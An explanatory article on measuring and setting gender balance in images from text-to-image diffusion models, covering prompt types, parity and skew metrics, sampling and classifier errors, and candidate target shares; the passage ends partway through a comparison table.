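# Gender balance in AI-generated images and faithfulness to the gender a user asks for

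## What a gender balance rule asks for, and what a faithful image asks for

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. When the prompt calls for a person, the image almost always shows someone viewers will take for a man or a woman, even if the prompt doesn't mention gender. When gender is unspecified, models tend to follow stereotypes, showing executives as men and nurses as women. Researchers have responded with balance rules, which set the proportion of women (or men) that these prompts should produce, usually one half. A poorly targeted rule can also change the people in images for which the user did specify a gender.

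For the prompt "a photo of a nurse", an image of a woman or a man would do equally well. A user could reasonably complain about gender only if many such images showed mostly women or mostly men. In *EquiSteer*, a paper on one balancing method, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) observe that current models almost always generate a woman for this prompt and a man for "a photo of a CEO". They trace the skew to the training data, since nothing in the prompts calls for it.

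With "a photo of a male nurse", a single image is enough to judge. If it shows a woman, the model has got it wrong, and no proportion over other images makes up for that. "A portrait of a pope" contains no gender word at all, but the Catholic Church admits only men to the office, and a user who wants an ordinary picture of a pope expects a man. (Somebody illustrating a novel about a female pope would presumably say so.)

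The nurse prompt is a neutral prompt because it describes a person without stating or implying their gender. "A photo of a male nurse" is an explicit prompt because it states the gender. The pope prompt is an implied-gender prompt, which has no gender word but settles the gender through a role, a named person or a historical setting. Gaintseva and colleagues call neutral prompts "attribute-neutral" and explicit prompts "attribute-specific".

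### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most research on gender balance concerns diffusion models, which Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems. (Autoregressive models, the main alternative, build an image piece by piece in sequence.)

A diffusion model starts from noise, a grid of random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. A separate neural network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a text embedding, a set of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The main network uses the grid and the embedding to estimate the noise, then removes a little of it. It repeats this step many times, until the grid holds a clean image or a compressed version that a decoder expands into pixels.

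*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compares images from a neutral prompt with images from the same prompt after replacing "person" with "woman" or "man". All three versions use the same seed, so they start from identical noise, and any difference between the images comes from that one word.

Words influence the image through cross-attention layers in the denoising network, which compute how much each word of the prompt should affect each small region of the image. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) identifies these layers as the key to how the image's layout relates to each word. Its method intervenes in them to replace one word's contribution, or to strengthen or weaken it, while keeping most of the picture. That makes cross-attention an obvious place to adjust gender, and EquiSteer works there.

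The last ingredient is guidance, which controls how hard the prompt pulls on the image. As the survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025) explains, developers randomly leave out the text for some training examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the program computes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference between them. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, write the rule as follows, with γ for the guidance strength:

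guided direction = γ × (direction with the prompt) + (1 − γ) × (direction without the prompt)

At γ = 1 the unprompted term vanishes. At γ = 5 the program takes five times the prompted direction and subtracts four times the unprompted one. This overshoots the prompted direction, towards whatever distinguishes prompted images from unprompted ones. Pfrommer and colleagues solved a simplified mathematical model of this exactly and found that guidance above γ = 1 magnifies the features typical of the prompt. It also crowds the images towards the one that the process would produce from a starting noise of all zeros, though only up to a limit. Both effects also appeared in large pretrained image models.

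They did not study gender, but a loss of variety might affect it. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports, for 33 occupations, the gap between the highest and lowest share of women across five guidance settings. The share changed with the setting, mainly at the low end of the scale. So a statement such as "this model draws 20% women for *doctor*" is incomplete without the guidance strength.

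### Why a prompt without gender still yields one

In English, a writer can mention "a boss addressing workers" without saying whether the boss is a man or a woman. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) use this example in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* to argue that a picture has to settle many details that a sentence can omit. They add that a model is likely to fall back on correlations in its training data when the prompt leaves a detail out. Such details include gender, lighting, camera angle and which foods make up a breakfast.

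Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways to respond to an ambiguous prompt. Under "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the picture leaves open what the text left open, for instance by showing a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Under "ambiguity in, diversity out", the system returns a set of images that covers the possible readings, so that "a boss" yields many different people. They expect the diversity approach to be more practical. A gender balance rule is in effect a version of that approach with the proportions fixed in advance. Both approaches require the output to specify whatever the input specifies, so if a user asks for eight tall buildings, a viewer should be able to count eight.

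Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, illustrate the difficulty by comparing image generation with its reverse, captioning. A captioning program that cannot tell the gender of someone in a photograph can write "a person", but an image generator has no equivalent, and Lin and colleagues call its output "inherently binary". This slightly overstates the limitation, because a generator could in principle produce pictures in which the person's gender is unclear. Their own captioning tests use a collection with 3,410 photographs labelled "unsure gender" because the person is hidden or photographed from behind. But a user who asks for a photo of a doctor usually wants to see the doctor's face.

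Every neutral prompt therefore produces some distribution of genders, whether or not anyone designed it. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports that when Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used diffusion model, was given the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, 65% of the images showed men. Nobody appears to have chosen that figure. It does not simply copy the web either, since men and women appeared equally often in a sample of 88,714 images from LAION-5B, the public collection used to train earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. Without a balance rule, the 65% stays in place, even though nobody has had to defend it.

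### Perceived gender, and why studies count two

A generated figure has no gender identity, so researchers count perceived gender, which is the gender that a human rater or a classifier assigns to the figure from its appearance. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) surveys how studies do this. Some run a gender classifier on the face. Others use a vision-language model to check whether the image is closer to "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man", or use a model that answers questions about images. A few pay people to judge the figure's gender.

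Most of the studies in that survey use two gender categories, though some add a non-binary or neutral one. Studies that use only two mostly give practical reasons. *MoESD* (2024), whose balancing method has one specialised component per gender, lists the two categories as a limitation and says that adding more would require more components and more precise ways of identifying bias. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) acknowledges in a footnote that sorting people into two genders by appearance has limitations and perpetuates stereotypes, but still does so because it needs labels at scale.

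Another problem is that non-binary people have no common look, so a classifier built to recognise them would have to rely on a stereotype. More engineering would not obviously fix this.

The two-category view of gender also results partly from which images researchers discard. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated 200 images for each of 3,217 neutral prompts on each of five models, or about 3.2 million images. Before calculating percentages, they removed images with no person and images with several people of different genders. This removed nearly three in ten images and left 2,293,295. The filtering is a sensible way to get clean counts, but "half women" in this literature means half of the figures that a classifier could sort by appearance.

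### Fairness that takes account of differences

The idea that a fair system should sometimes treat groups alike and sometimes not has its own history in work on language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for such models and found that 32 of them rested on the premise that any difference in treatment is a fault. A model could do well on those tests by ignoring group membership altogether. In many situations that gives wrong answers. The compulsory draft in the United States applies to men and not to women, and a model that denies this in the name of equality has made a factual error. (Wang and colleagues open with an image case, the racially diverse Nazis that Google's Gemini produced in 2024.)

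They call the missing ability difference awareness and built eight tests of 2,000 questions each to measure it. In each test, half the questions require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them the same. The DiffAware score is the share of the first half on which the model picks the correct group. A model could raise that score by drawing distinctions everywhere, so a second score, CtxtAware, divides the number of correct distinctions by that number plus the number of unwarranted ones. Some existing methods for reducing bias made difference awareness worse.

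Wang and colleagues also distinguish between questions about how the world is, questions about how it should be, and tests that leave open which of the two is meant. The prompt "A photo of a doctor" seems to leave this open, because the user has not said whether the picture should reflect the medical profession as it is or as it ought to be. The target gender share therefore needs a separate argument.

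Researchers disagree about why models fail these tests. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models often have the ability but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same when they must spot a relevant difference and act on it in one step. They split the task so that the model first labels the situation as one for equal or different treatment, and then answers. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, compared with four ways of asking the question in one stage. The finding concerns text, and image generators do not reason through a prompt this way, but their task can still be divided into deciding whether the prompt already settles the gender and, if it does not, choosing which gender to draw.

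Lin and colleagues extended difference awareness from language models to systems that handle images. They say they were the first to do this, although Wang and colleagues had already credited earlier work with raising the problem for demographic representation in generated images.

### The two requirements in formal terms

A balancing method is any change to the prompt, the model or the generation process meant to bring images from neutral prompts closer to the target share. Lin and colleagues set three conditions for a good balancing method in a paper that first appeared in December 2025 and then at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026. Let P(man) be the probability that a gender classifier labels the generated figure a man, and likewise for the other labels.

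- For every neutral prompt, after balancing: P(man) / P(woman) ≈ 1.
- For every explicit prompt: P(stated gender) after balancing / P(stated gender) before balancing ≈ 1.
- For every prompt: the distance between the text embeddings before and after balancing is at most ε, a small constant.

The condition on neutral prompts must hold for every prompt. A model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would be balanced on average but fail on both prompts. The condition also covers only the number of women and men. Wu and colleagues distinguish bias in who appears from bias in what surrounds them, such as clothes, objects and background. A model could draw as many women as men and still show them in different settings.

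For explicit prompts, a balanced model is compared with the same model before balancing. Gaintseva and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, produced a man for "a photo of a male teacher" 96% of the time without balancing. A balancing method that leaves this rate unchanged meets the condition, even though 4% of the images still show a woman. This is a fair way to assign blame, since the method did not cause those errors. The errors it does cause are overrides, in which balancing produces a gender other than the one the prompt stated or implied. But users have no reason to care which component went wrong, so Gaintseva and colleagues set the target for explicit prompts at 100%. The two standards are the same when the original model makes no mistakes, as in Lin and colleagues' own tests. With a weaker model they differ, because one that followed explicit prompts only 70%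 of the time could do the same after balancing and still meet the condition.

A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) therefore treats the wrong gender on an explicit prompt and a skewed mix on neutral prompts as separate failures, and measures each on its own prompts. For example, an unmodified model automatically meets the conditions on explicit prompts and on meaning, because nothing has changed, but its skew on neutral prompts remains. A generator that picks a gender by coin toss and ignores the prompt's gender words would produce an even mix on neutral prompts but get about half of all explicit requests wrong.

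The condition on meaning is the loosest of the three. It limits how far the embedding moves but not in which direction. A short move along the direction that encodes gender could matter more to the user than a longer move that changes the wallpaper in the image.

Lin and colleagues sort all prompts into two sets, a neutral one for prompts "without explicit gender specification" and an explicit one for prompts with "clear gender cues". A prompt for a portrait of a pope fits both descriptions, because it doesn't state a gender but the word "pope" implies a man. If the prompt goes into the neutral set, the formula requires half of the popes in the images to be women, whereas in the explicit set the pope stays a man. The formula works either way, so the result depends on who or what sorts the prompts.

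## Measuring gender balance: ratios, parity gaps and the errors in counting

To measure gender balance on neutral prompts, researchers generate a set of images, label each figure as a woman or a man, and count the labels. They convert these counts into scores in several ways, and for the same images, one score can indicate perfect balance while another indicates almost none. The labels also contain errors, which do not reliably cancel out.

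### Scoring the same forty images

Suppose a generator makes ten images for each of four neutral prompts, with the invented results below and a target of one half.

| Prompt | Women | Men | Share of women | Parity gap | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Teacher | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.10 | 60% |
| Doctor | 2 | 8 | 20% | 0.30 | 80% |
| CEO | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0.50 | 100% |
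| All forty images pooled | 18 | 22 | 45% | 0.05 | 55% |
| Average of the four prompts | – | – | 45% | 0.35 | 85% |

The measures have these formulas:

- Share of women: p = women ÷ (women + men)
- Male-to-female ratio: men ÷ women
- Parity gap: |p − 1/n|, where n is the number of gender categories
- Skew: the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over prompts
- Share of single-gender prompts: prompts whose images all show one gender ÷ all prompts

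Taken together, the forty images are close to balanced, with 45% women, a male-to-female ratio of about 1.2 (22 ÷ 18) and a parity gap of 0.05. The individual prompts are much less balanced. Their average parity gap is 0.35, the skew is 85%, and half of them produced only one gender.

The share of women is the easiest figure to read, and it shows which gender is missing. The ratio of men to women gives the same information less conveniently, and it is undefined for the CEO prompt because there are no women to divide by. Averaging ratios is also misleading. If one prompt gives nine men to one woman and another gives one man to nine women, the ratios are 9 and 0.11. Their average of about 4.6 looks like a strong lean towards men, although the two prompts are equally lopsided in opposite directions.

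The parity gap, which Gaintseva and colleagues use, counts a skew towards women the same as a skew towards men, so the two cannot cancel out across prompts. But it does not show which gender dominates. In their tests, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew women in 15% of its images of pilots, and an earlier balancing method called Fair Diffusion raised that to 74%. The parity gap fell from 0.35 to 0.24, which counts as an improvement, although the skew towards men had become a skew towards women.

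With two categories, skew is always 0.5 plus the parity gap, so it adds no information and has the same drawback. But skew is easier to explain. The table's average skew of 0.85 means that, for the average prompt, 85% of the images show the same gender.

Some papers rescale the gap, which makes their numbers hard to compare. In a paper on a method that can steer any attribute a user describes in words, d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, report a "fairness discrepancy". For two genders this is √2 × |p − 1/2|, the straight-line distance between the observed pair of shares and an even split. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, whose method edits the text embedding, use a score that runs the other way, from 0 for a single group to 1 for equal groups:

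score = 1 − (sum of |pᵢ − 1/k| over the k groups) ÷ (2 × (1 − 1/k))

With two genders this comes to 1 minus twice the parity gap. The average gap of 0.35 in the table would therefore appear as 0.49 in one paper and 0.30 in the other. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, d'Audiffret and colleagues cite a discrepancy of 0.564, and Gaintseva and colleagues found an average gap of 0.403. The first looks much worse until one divides it by √2, which gives 0.40. (The two papers used different occupations, so the close match is partly luck.)

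The share of single-gender prompts comes from Google's *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on the image generator of that name. On general prompts that call for people, the ratio of masculine to feminine figures moved from 67.3 : 32.7 in Imagen 2 to 62.5 : 37.5 in Imagen 3. Between the same two models, the share of prompts whose images all showed one gender fell from 50.00% to 15.48%, a change that the ratio alone would mostly have missed.

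This measure has a weakness, since one woman among 99 men is enough to take a prompt off the list. It also depends heavily on the number of images per prompt, so the figure is hard to interpret without that number. A generator that draws men 90% of the time will produce ten men in a row in about 35% of attempts, but almost never a hundred in a row.

In a Google test with 140 professions and 100 images for each, the share of feminine figures rose from 30% to 36% between the two models. But counts of women and men miss differences such as age. In Imagen 3's images, 86% of the feminine figures looked younger than 35, compared with 60% of the masculine ones.

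### Pooled and per-occupation scores

The most important choice is whether to calculate the parity gap across all images together or for each occupation and then average. Suppose a generator produces 100 images of nurses, 95 of them women, and 100 images of CEOs, 5 of them women. Half of the 200 images show women, so the pooled gap is 0. But the share of women in each occupation is 0.45 away from one half, so the average gap is 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5. Pooling hides how closely the generator follows both stereotypes because the two imbalances cancel out.

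When every prompt has the same number of images, pooling can't make a generator look worse, because the pooled gap is never larger than the average of the separate gaps. It is smaller whenever two prompts lean in opposite directions. The pooled figure also depends on which prompts the researcher picks. In the table of forty images, adding a fifth prompt that yields ten women, say "secretary", would move the pooled share of women from 45% to 56% without any change to the generator. Google mentions the risk that a biased model can score well on a test set with as many stereotypically feminine prompts as masculine ones.

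Gaintseva and colleagues, for example, tested their own method, EquiSteer, against FairImagen on prompts in FairImagen's style and published both kinds of score. "Steps" here means the number of denoising steps.

| Method | Steps | Pooled gap | Average gap by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairImagen | 10 | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| FairImagen | 28 | 0.105 | 0.382 |
| EquiSteer | 10 | 0.008 | 0.173 |
| EquiSteer | 28 | 0.003 | 0.180 |

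At 10 steps, FairImagen's pooled score is about ten points from an even split, which many people would accept, but its score by occupation is 37 points away. Unmodified Stable Diffusion XL, the generator underneath both methods here, had an average gap of 0.381 in the paper's main test. That test used other prompts, so the comparison is loose, but FairImagen may not have balanced individual occupations at all in this set-up. EquiSteer also looks much better pooled than by occupation. Its pooled gap of 0.008 is nearly perfect, but the typical occupation was still split about 67 to 33.

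Gaintseva and colleagues tested FairImagen against their own method. They ran the publicly shared version for Stable Diffusion XL, whereas Fu and colleagues had built FairImagen for Stable Diffusion 3. The ranking of the two methods is therefore less certain than the lesson about pooling, which holds for both.

The pooled score measures the share of women among all the people a generator draws, which might matter to someone filling a whole website with pictures. It cannot show whether the prompt "a photo of a nurse" ever produces a man.

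An average over occupations also hides some information, though less. d'Audiffret and colleagues report an average discrepancy of 0.200 for their method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, equivalent to a parity gap of 0.14. That average covers four occupations, with women making up 51% of doctors, 57% of firefighters, 71% of nurses and 77% of receptionists. The method came close to parity for doctors but not for receptionists. They explain, plausibly, that the unmodified model practically never draws male nurses or receptionists, and their kind of guidance can only push towards images the model can produce. A list of shares by occupation takes up little space and shows these differences, along with which gender is overrepresented, which the gap leaves out.

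### Which images have to balance

A single picture can't satisfy or break a parity rule, so the rule has to specify which set of images it covers. Researchers have used at least three such sets.

EquiSteer aims for balance across repeated runs. For each neutral prompt, it picks a gender with equal probability, independently of every other image. Over thousands of requests the shares should settle near one half, but small sets will often be uneven. If a user asks for four pictures of a doctor and the method works perfectly, all four will show the same gender 12.5% of the time, and the set will split two and two only 37.5% of the time, so getting four men does not show that the method is faulty.

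d'Audiffret and colleagues balance within a batch, a group of images that the program generates together. At each denoising step where the guidance acts, their program ranks the images by how much each one currently resembles a photo of a woman. It then pushes the top half further towards women and the rest towards men. If the pushes succeed, a batch of four contains two women and two men every time. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the proportion holds for the batch and not for the individual image. Somebody who requests one picture at a time gives the program nothing to divide.

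A picture can show equal numbers of men and women and still put them in stereotyped roles, such as a male CEO with a female nurse. Gaintseva and colleagues tested prompts with two people, such as a CEO and a nurse in a meeting, and reported that EquiSteer reduced the parity gap from 0.262 to 0.045 on Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 0.295 to 0.155 on SANA, a newer generator. Their classifier compares the whole picture with two captions and picks one gender, even when there are two people in it, so we can learn little from these gaps about who plays which role. Measuring that would require labelling each person separately and recording their occupation alongside their gender.

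A smaller problem is that Fu and colleagues count people rather than pictures, so a crowd scene with eight men has the same weight as eight portraits.

### How many images are enough

Even with perfect labels, a sample of images gives only an estimate of the generator's real share. For independent images, the usual 95% interval around an observed share p from n images is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

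For a share of 0.5, the 95% margin of error is ±0.098 with 100 images and ±0.031 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. A result of 43% women is therefore compatible with an even generator if it comes from 100 images, but not if it comes from 1,000. When two methods are compared using 100 images each, shares near one half have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

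*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a comparison of several generations of image models, applies this interval to 80 combinations of occupation and open-source model. In 16 of them, the share fell within 9.8 points of one half, and the paper marks these as indicative only. The other 64 lie outside the interval. If every combination were balanced, chance alone would put only about four of the 80 there.

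The standard formula works badly when the share of women is near 0% or 100%. If none of 100 images of a CEO shows a woman, it gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the generator never draws women as CEOs. But a generator that draws women 3% of the time would produce no women in 100 images about one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. If a method fixes the numbers of women and men in each batch, the total varies less than it would with independent images, so the interval is too wide.

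A less familiar effect of small samples is that they inflate the parity gap and the skew. Neither measure can fall below its value for perfect balance, so random variation around an even split can only raise it. A generator equally likely to show a man or a woman in each image would have an average gap of about 0.12 with ten images per prompt, 0.04 with 100, and 0.013 with 1,000. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this bias, because the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

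Fu and colleagues generated 12 images per prompt. With so few images, chance would give a perfectly balanced generator an average score of about 0.77 instead of 1 if the score is calculated prompt by prompt. The same effect may explain some of EquiSteer's gap of 0.173 in the comparison with FairImagen, since a perfect method would have scored about 0.11 with 12 images per occupation. FairImagen's gap of 0.372 is far too large to explain this way.

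The number of images per prompt matters more than the total. In Google's test of 140 professions, the 14,000 images give the overall share of women to within about one percentage point, but the share for any one profession, based on 100 images, could be off by up to ten points either way.

### When the classifier gets the gender wrong

More images do nothing about labelling errors. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of the women and 90% of the men, and labels the rest as the other gender. The share of women it finds is then:

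measured share = p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × 0.10

Suppose half the people in a set of images are women, and a classifier labels 95% of the women correctly but mistakes 10% of the men for women. The measured share of women would be 0.475 (women labeled correctly) + 0.05 (men mistaken for women), or 52.5%. This is higher than the true share because the classifier mislabels more men than women.

An error of 2.5 points is tolerable, but the error grows when the images are skewed. If only 5% of the CEO images show women, the same classifier labels 14% as women, because there are many men to mislabel as women and few women to mislabel as men. If 95% of the nurse images show women, it labels 91% as women. In the earlier pooling example, these errors would shrink the average gap from 0.45 to 0.38. An unmodified generator therefore looks fairer than it is, and a balancing method that works appears to reduce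 the gap by less than it does.

The remedy is to run the formula backwards:

corrected share = (measured share − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10)

To correct a measured share of women for classifier error, one subtracts the rate at which the classifier labels men as women, then divides by the rate at which it correctly labels women minus that error rate. With an error rate of 10% and a correct rate of 95%, a measured share of 52.5% becomes 0.425 ÷ 0.85, or 50%.

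This correction comes from *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023), which tested how much such errors matter in practice. The researchers paid people to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and labelled about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion in a similar way. They treated the human labels as the truth and compared classifiers' results with them. For one face generator, the true share of women was 64.2%. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% estimated 61.0%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, which recognised 80% of women and 92% of men, estimated 53.2%, which would have made a clearly skewed generator look almost even.

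On Stable Diffusion, the classifier was more accurate and the errors were smaller. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", people labelled 18.6% of the images as women and the classifier labelled 20.3%. The corrected estimate was 18.7%. An error of under two percentage points is too small to change the overall judgement of that generator, but it can be larger than the difference between two balancing methods. Teo and colleagues point to an earlier method that reported a relative improvement of 2.35%, while the classifier it relied on had a relative error of about 5% in their tests.

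Their data also show that prompt wording changes the measured share of women by many times more than labelling error does. By the human labels, Stable Diffusion drew 22.6% women for "one person" and 54.8% for "a person", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. A measured share therefore applies only to the exact wording used, and two researchers who both believed they were measuring the model's default could report opposite skews.

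The correction needs separate error rates for women and men, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't supply. Teo and colleagues took the rates from real photographs of celebrities and found that they carried over well to generated faces, but those were plain pictures of faces. A surgeon in a mask or a welder behind a visor is harder to label, so the error rates may differ between occupations. If they do, using one pair of rates for all occupations would correct some shares too much and others too little. d'Audiffret and colleagues apply the correction to gender for their face generators, for which they had labelled photographs, but not for Stable Diffusion.

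Correcting for classifier errors also widens the margin of sampling error, since dividing by 0.85 turns ±0.098 into ±0.115. The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as a corrected share of about −6% when the classifier above labels 5% of the images as women. With a large sample, a negative share is a sign that the assumed error rates are wrong for these images.

### Choosing a labeller

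Researchers' labellers differ in what they look at and how they handle unclear cases. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that some of the usual objections to gender classifiers don't apply to generated images, because there is no real person to misgender. It still recommends less direct methods where possible, so that classifying people by gender doesn't become normal practice.

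A common choice for labelling gender is CLIP, a model that picks whichever of two captions, one per gender, fits the picture better. This is quick, but it always returns one of the two labels, even for a figure seen from behind. CLIP also uses the whole picture, so a nurse's uniform could affect the label. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to process prompts, so the generator and the labeller may share stereotypes.

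Face classifiers avoid part of this problem. d'Audiffret and colleagues crop the face out of each Stable Diffusion image and pass it to FairFace, a classifier trained on a set of photographs balanced by race, gender and age. They also use one model to steer the generator and another to count the results. This is a sensible precaution, because a method that steers towards images its own labeller classifies as women could raise the score without changing what people see.

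They average FairFace's probabilities for these images, though, rather than counting its decisions, so an image with a 60% probability of showing a woman counts as 0.6 of a woman. This takes the classifier's uncertainty into account, but uncertainty can also make the images look balanced. A classifier that could not distinguish women from men at all would give every image 0.5, which would average to a perfectly even split.

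Fu and colleagues and *Newer Is Not Fairer* both use labels from DeepFace, another face classifier. In the latter, one of the researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. That is 96%, but with so few images the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, and the check can't give reliable separate rates for women and men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* acknowledges these weaknesses but argues that they cannot overturn its main result, that 76.4% of the figures were men. It is right about the direction of the skew, because no classifier near that accuracy would turn an even split into 76%, but the exact percentage is less certain.

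Vision-language models label images by answering questions about them. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* uses one called BLIP-2 on images of 83 occupations, asking whether the person looks like a male or a female. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) asks the same model for the person's "perceived gender". *BiasIG* (2026), a set of bias tests, trains a newer model further on the FairFace photographs. If that model returns "unknown" or finds no person, the program asks again and discards the image if the problem persists.

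Researchers still use human labels as the standard for checking the programs. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions, the researchers themselves labelled 15,000 images from six generators. They found this easy because the figures had strongly marked sexual characteristics, and they saw no androgynous figures. They replaced 68 images that showed both genders or nobody. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* used a stricter method. Three people labelled each of 17,000 images as male, female or unsure, and if they disagreed or were unsure, the researchers kept generating new images until all three agreed.

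Discarding unclear images simplifies the data but can bias the count. Suppose a set shows 50 women and 50 men, and 10 of the women are hard to identify under surgical caps and masks. Without those 10, the share of women drops to 40 out of 90, or 44%. Discarding unclear images can also hide a side effect of balancing. Fu and colleagues warn that removing gender information from a prompt can produce overly neutral figures, such as a man who looks feminine, and they add random variation to prevent this. If a method made a fifth of its figures ambiguous and the labellers replaced them all, the final score would not reflect the problem. Reporting the number of unclear images for each method would reveal it and take little extra work.

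Gaintseva and colleagues' check of CLIP is the most thorough test of a labeller in these papers. Two people from their laboratory labelled 200 images for gender, half from Stable Diffusion XL and half from SANA, without knowing which images EquiSteer had altered or how CLIP had labelled them. They could mark an image as uncertain, and they agreed with each other almost perfectly. Labels from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, matched each person's on at least 99% of the images, and CLIP's labels matched each person's on at least 97%.

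Because GPT-4o's labels matched people's so closely, the researchers used it to label a larger set of about 1,600 images per generator. CLIP's labels matched GPT-4o's on 98.4% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL and 99.7% of those from SANA. These percentages cover only the easier cases, because they exclude the images that GPT-4o labelled uncertain, about 65 for Stable Diffusion XL and two for SANA. They also apply only to gender, and CLIP did much worse on race, recognising only 26% of the white figures from Stable Diffusion XL and 5% of those from SANA.

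For gender, the choice between CLIP and GPT-4o hardly matters on these images. With EquiSteer, Stable Diffusion XL had an average gap of 0.239 when CLIP labelled the images and 0.243 when GPT-4o did. Both are far above the paper's main result for the same method and generator, 0.075, and a third test in the paper gives 0.120. Sampling error cannot explain the difference between 0.075 and 0.239 with 100 or more images for each of eight occupations, and neither can the choice of labeller, so the runs must have differed in some other way. EquiSteer improved on the unmodified generator in all three tests, but the size of the improvement is much less certain than three decimal places suggest.

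One result from the human labels appears to contradict the rest. By those labels, EquiSteer moved the share of women further from one half, from 42% to 39% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 36% to 24% on SANA. Each figure comes from only 50 images pooled over eight occupations. Pooling lets opposite stereotypes cancel, which makes the unmodified generators look more balanced, and with so few images the interval around one half is ±14 points. Both Stable Diffusion XL figures fall inside that interval. The 24% for SANA falls outside it, which suggests that EquiSteer left SANA drawing too many men overall, even though it cut the average gap by occupation from 0.474 to 0.146 in the larger set.

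## Which share of women and men to aim for

Most of the scores above use an even split as the target, but researchers have used or discussed at least five targets. For the same job, these targets can differ by nearly 50 images in a hundred.

### Five candidate targets

The most common target is equal shares for every occupation. *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Fair Diffusion, calls this an assumption and accepts any share within four percentage points of 50%. EquiSteer and BioPro also aim for 50%. The best argument for this target is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to prefer either gender, so neither should appear more often. The rule needs no statistics and works as well for "a person walking a dog" as for "a nurse". Google's report on Imagen 3 gives a related reason, that images should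 reflect that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse. This is a good reason to show both genders regularly, but a share of 30% for either one would also do that.

Another option is to match the share of women in images of each occupation to their actual share of its workforce. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) calls this the "reality model" and compares it with a balanced model and one that exaggerates stereotypes, without recommending one. The argument for the reality model is that people who learn about a job partly from pictures would get an accurate impression of its gender balance. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025), a balancing method that uses a language model, offers workforce statistics as an option, although its tests used equal shares.

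A generator could instead match the share of women in its training images, which would make the developer responsible only for any skew the model adds. Friedrich and colleagues use this share to check whether Stable Diffusion amplifies the skew in its training data, LAION-5B, but they don't propose it as a goal. It would be a poor goal because, as they note, LAION-5B contains many stock photos and represents neither reality nor the whole internet. Only about 5% of the occupations they examined were close to balanced in it.

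The choice could also be left to the user or to the organisation that runs the generator. Fair Diffusion accepts any proportion, such as 70 to 30 or the workforce shares of the user's country. Friedrich and colleagues also suggest that an advertiser might over-represent a group for a while to draw attention to discrimination. The argument for choice is that purposes differ. A hospital trying to recruit men as nurses wants different pictures from a publisher illustrating a history of nursing, and each knows its purpose better than the developer does. But someone could also use this control to make a skew worse, as Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge. Many users will never change the setting, so the developer still has to pick a default.

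The most modest proposal sets no target share and only rules out images that are more lopsided than the occupation itself. Sakurai and Sato give this as a reason for using workforce statistics, which would make the images "at least as balanced" as the real world. People who disagree about whether images should reflect the world or improve on it can still agree that images shouldn't be more stereotyped than the world is. Image search has fallen short of this standard. Kay and colleagues estimated that about 45% of Google's image results in 2013 showed women for an occupation with 50% women. *An Image of Society* (2021) put the figure at 42% in a comparison with the 2020 workforce.

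### Nurses and electricians under each target

Suppose women make up 88% of nurses and 3% of electricians, roughly as in the United States. Suppose also that women appear in 80% of the training images of nurses and 10% of the training images of electricians, and that a user has chosen a 70 to 30 split in favour of the more common gender. The table shows how many of 100 images should show women under each target. It also shows whether two imaginary generators meet each target, within the four-point margin that Friedrich and colleagues use. Generator A draws 86 women as nurses and 5 as electricians, and generator B draws 52 and 47.

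| Target | Women per 100 nurses | Women per 100 electricians | Generator A (86 and 5) | Generator B (52 and 47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | Fails | Passes |
| Workforce share | 88 | 3 | Passes | Fails |
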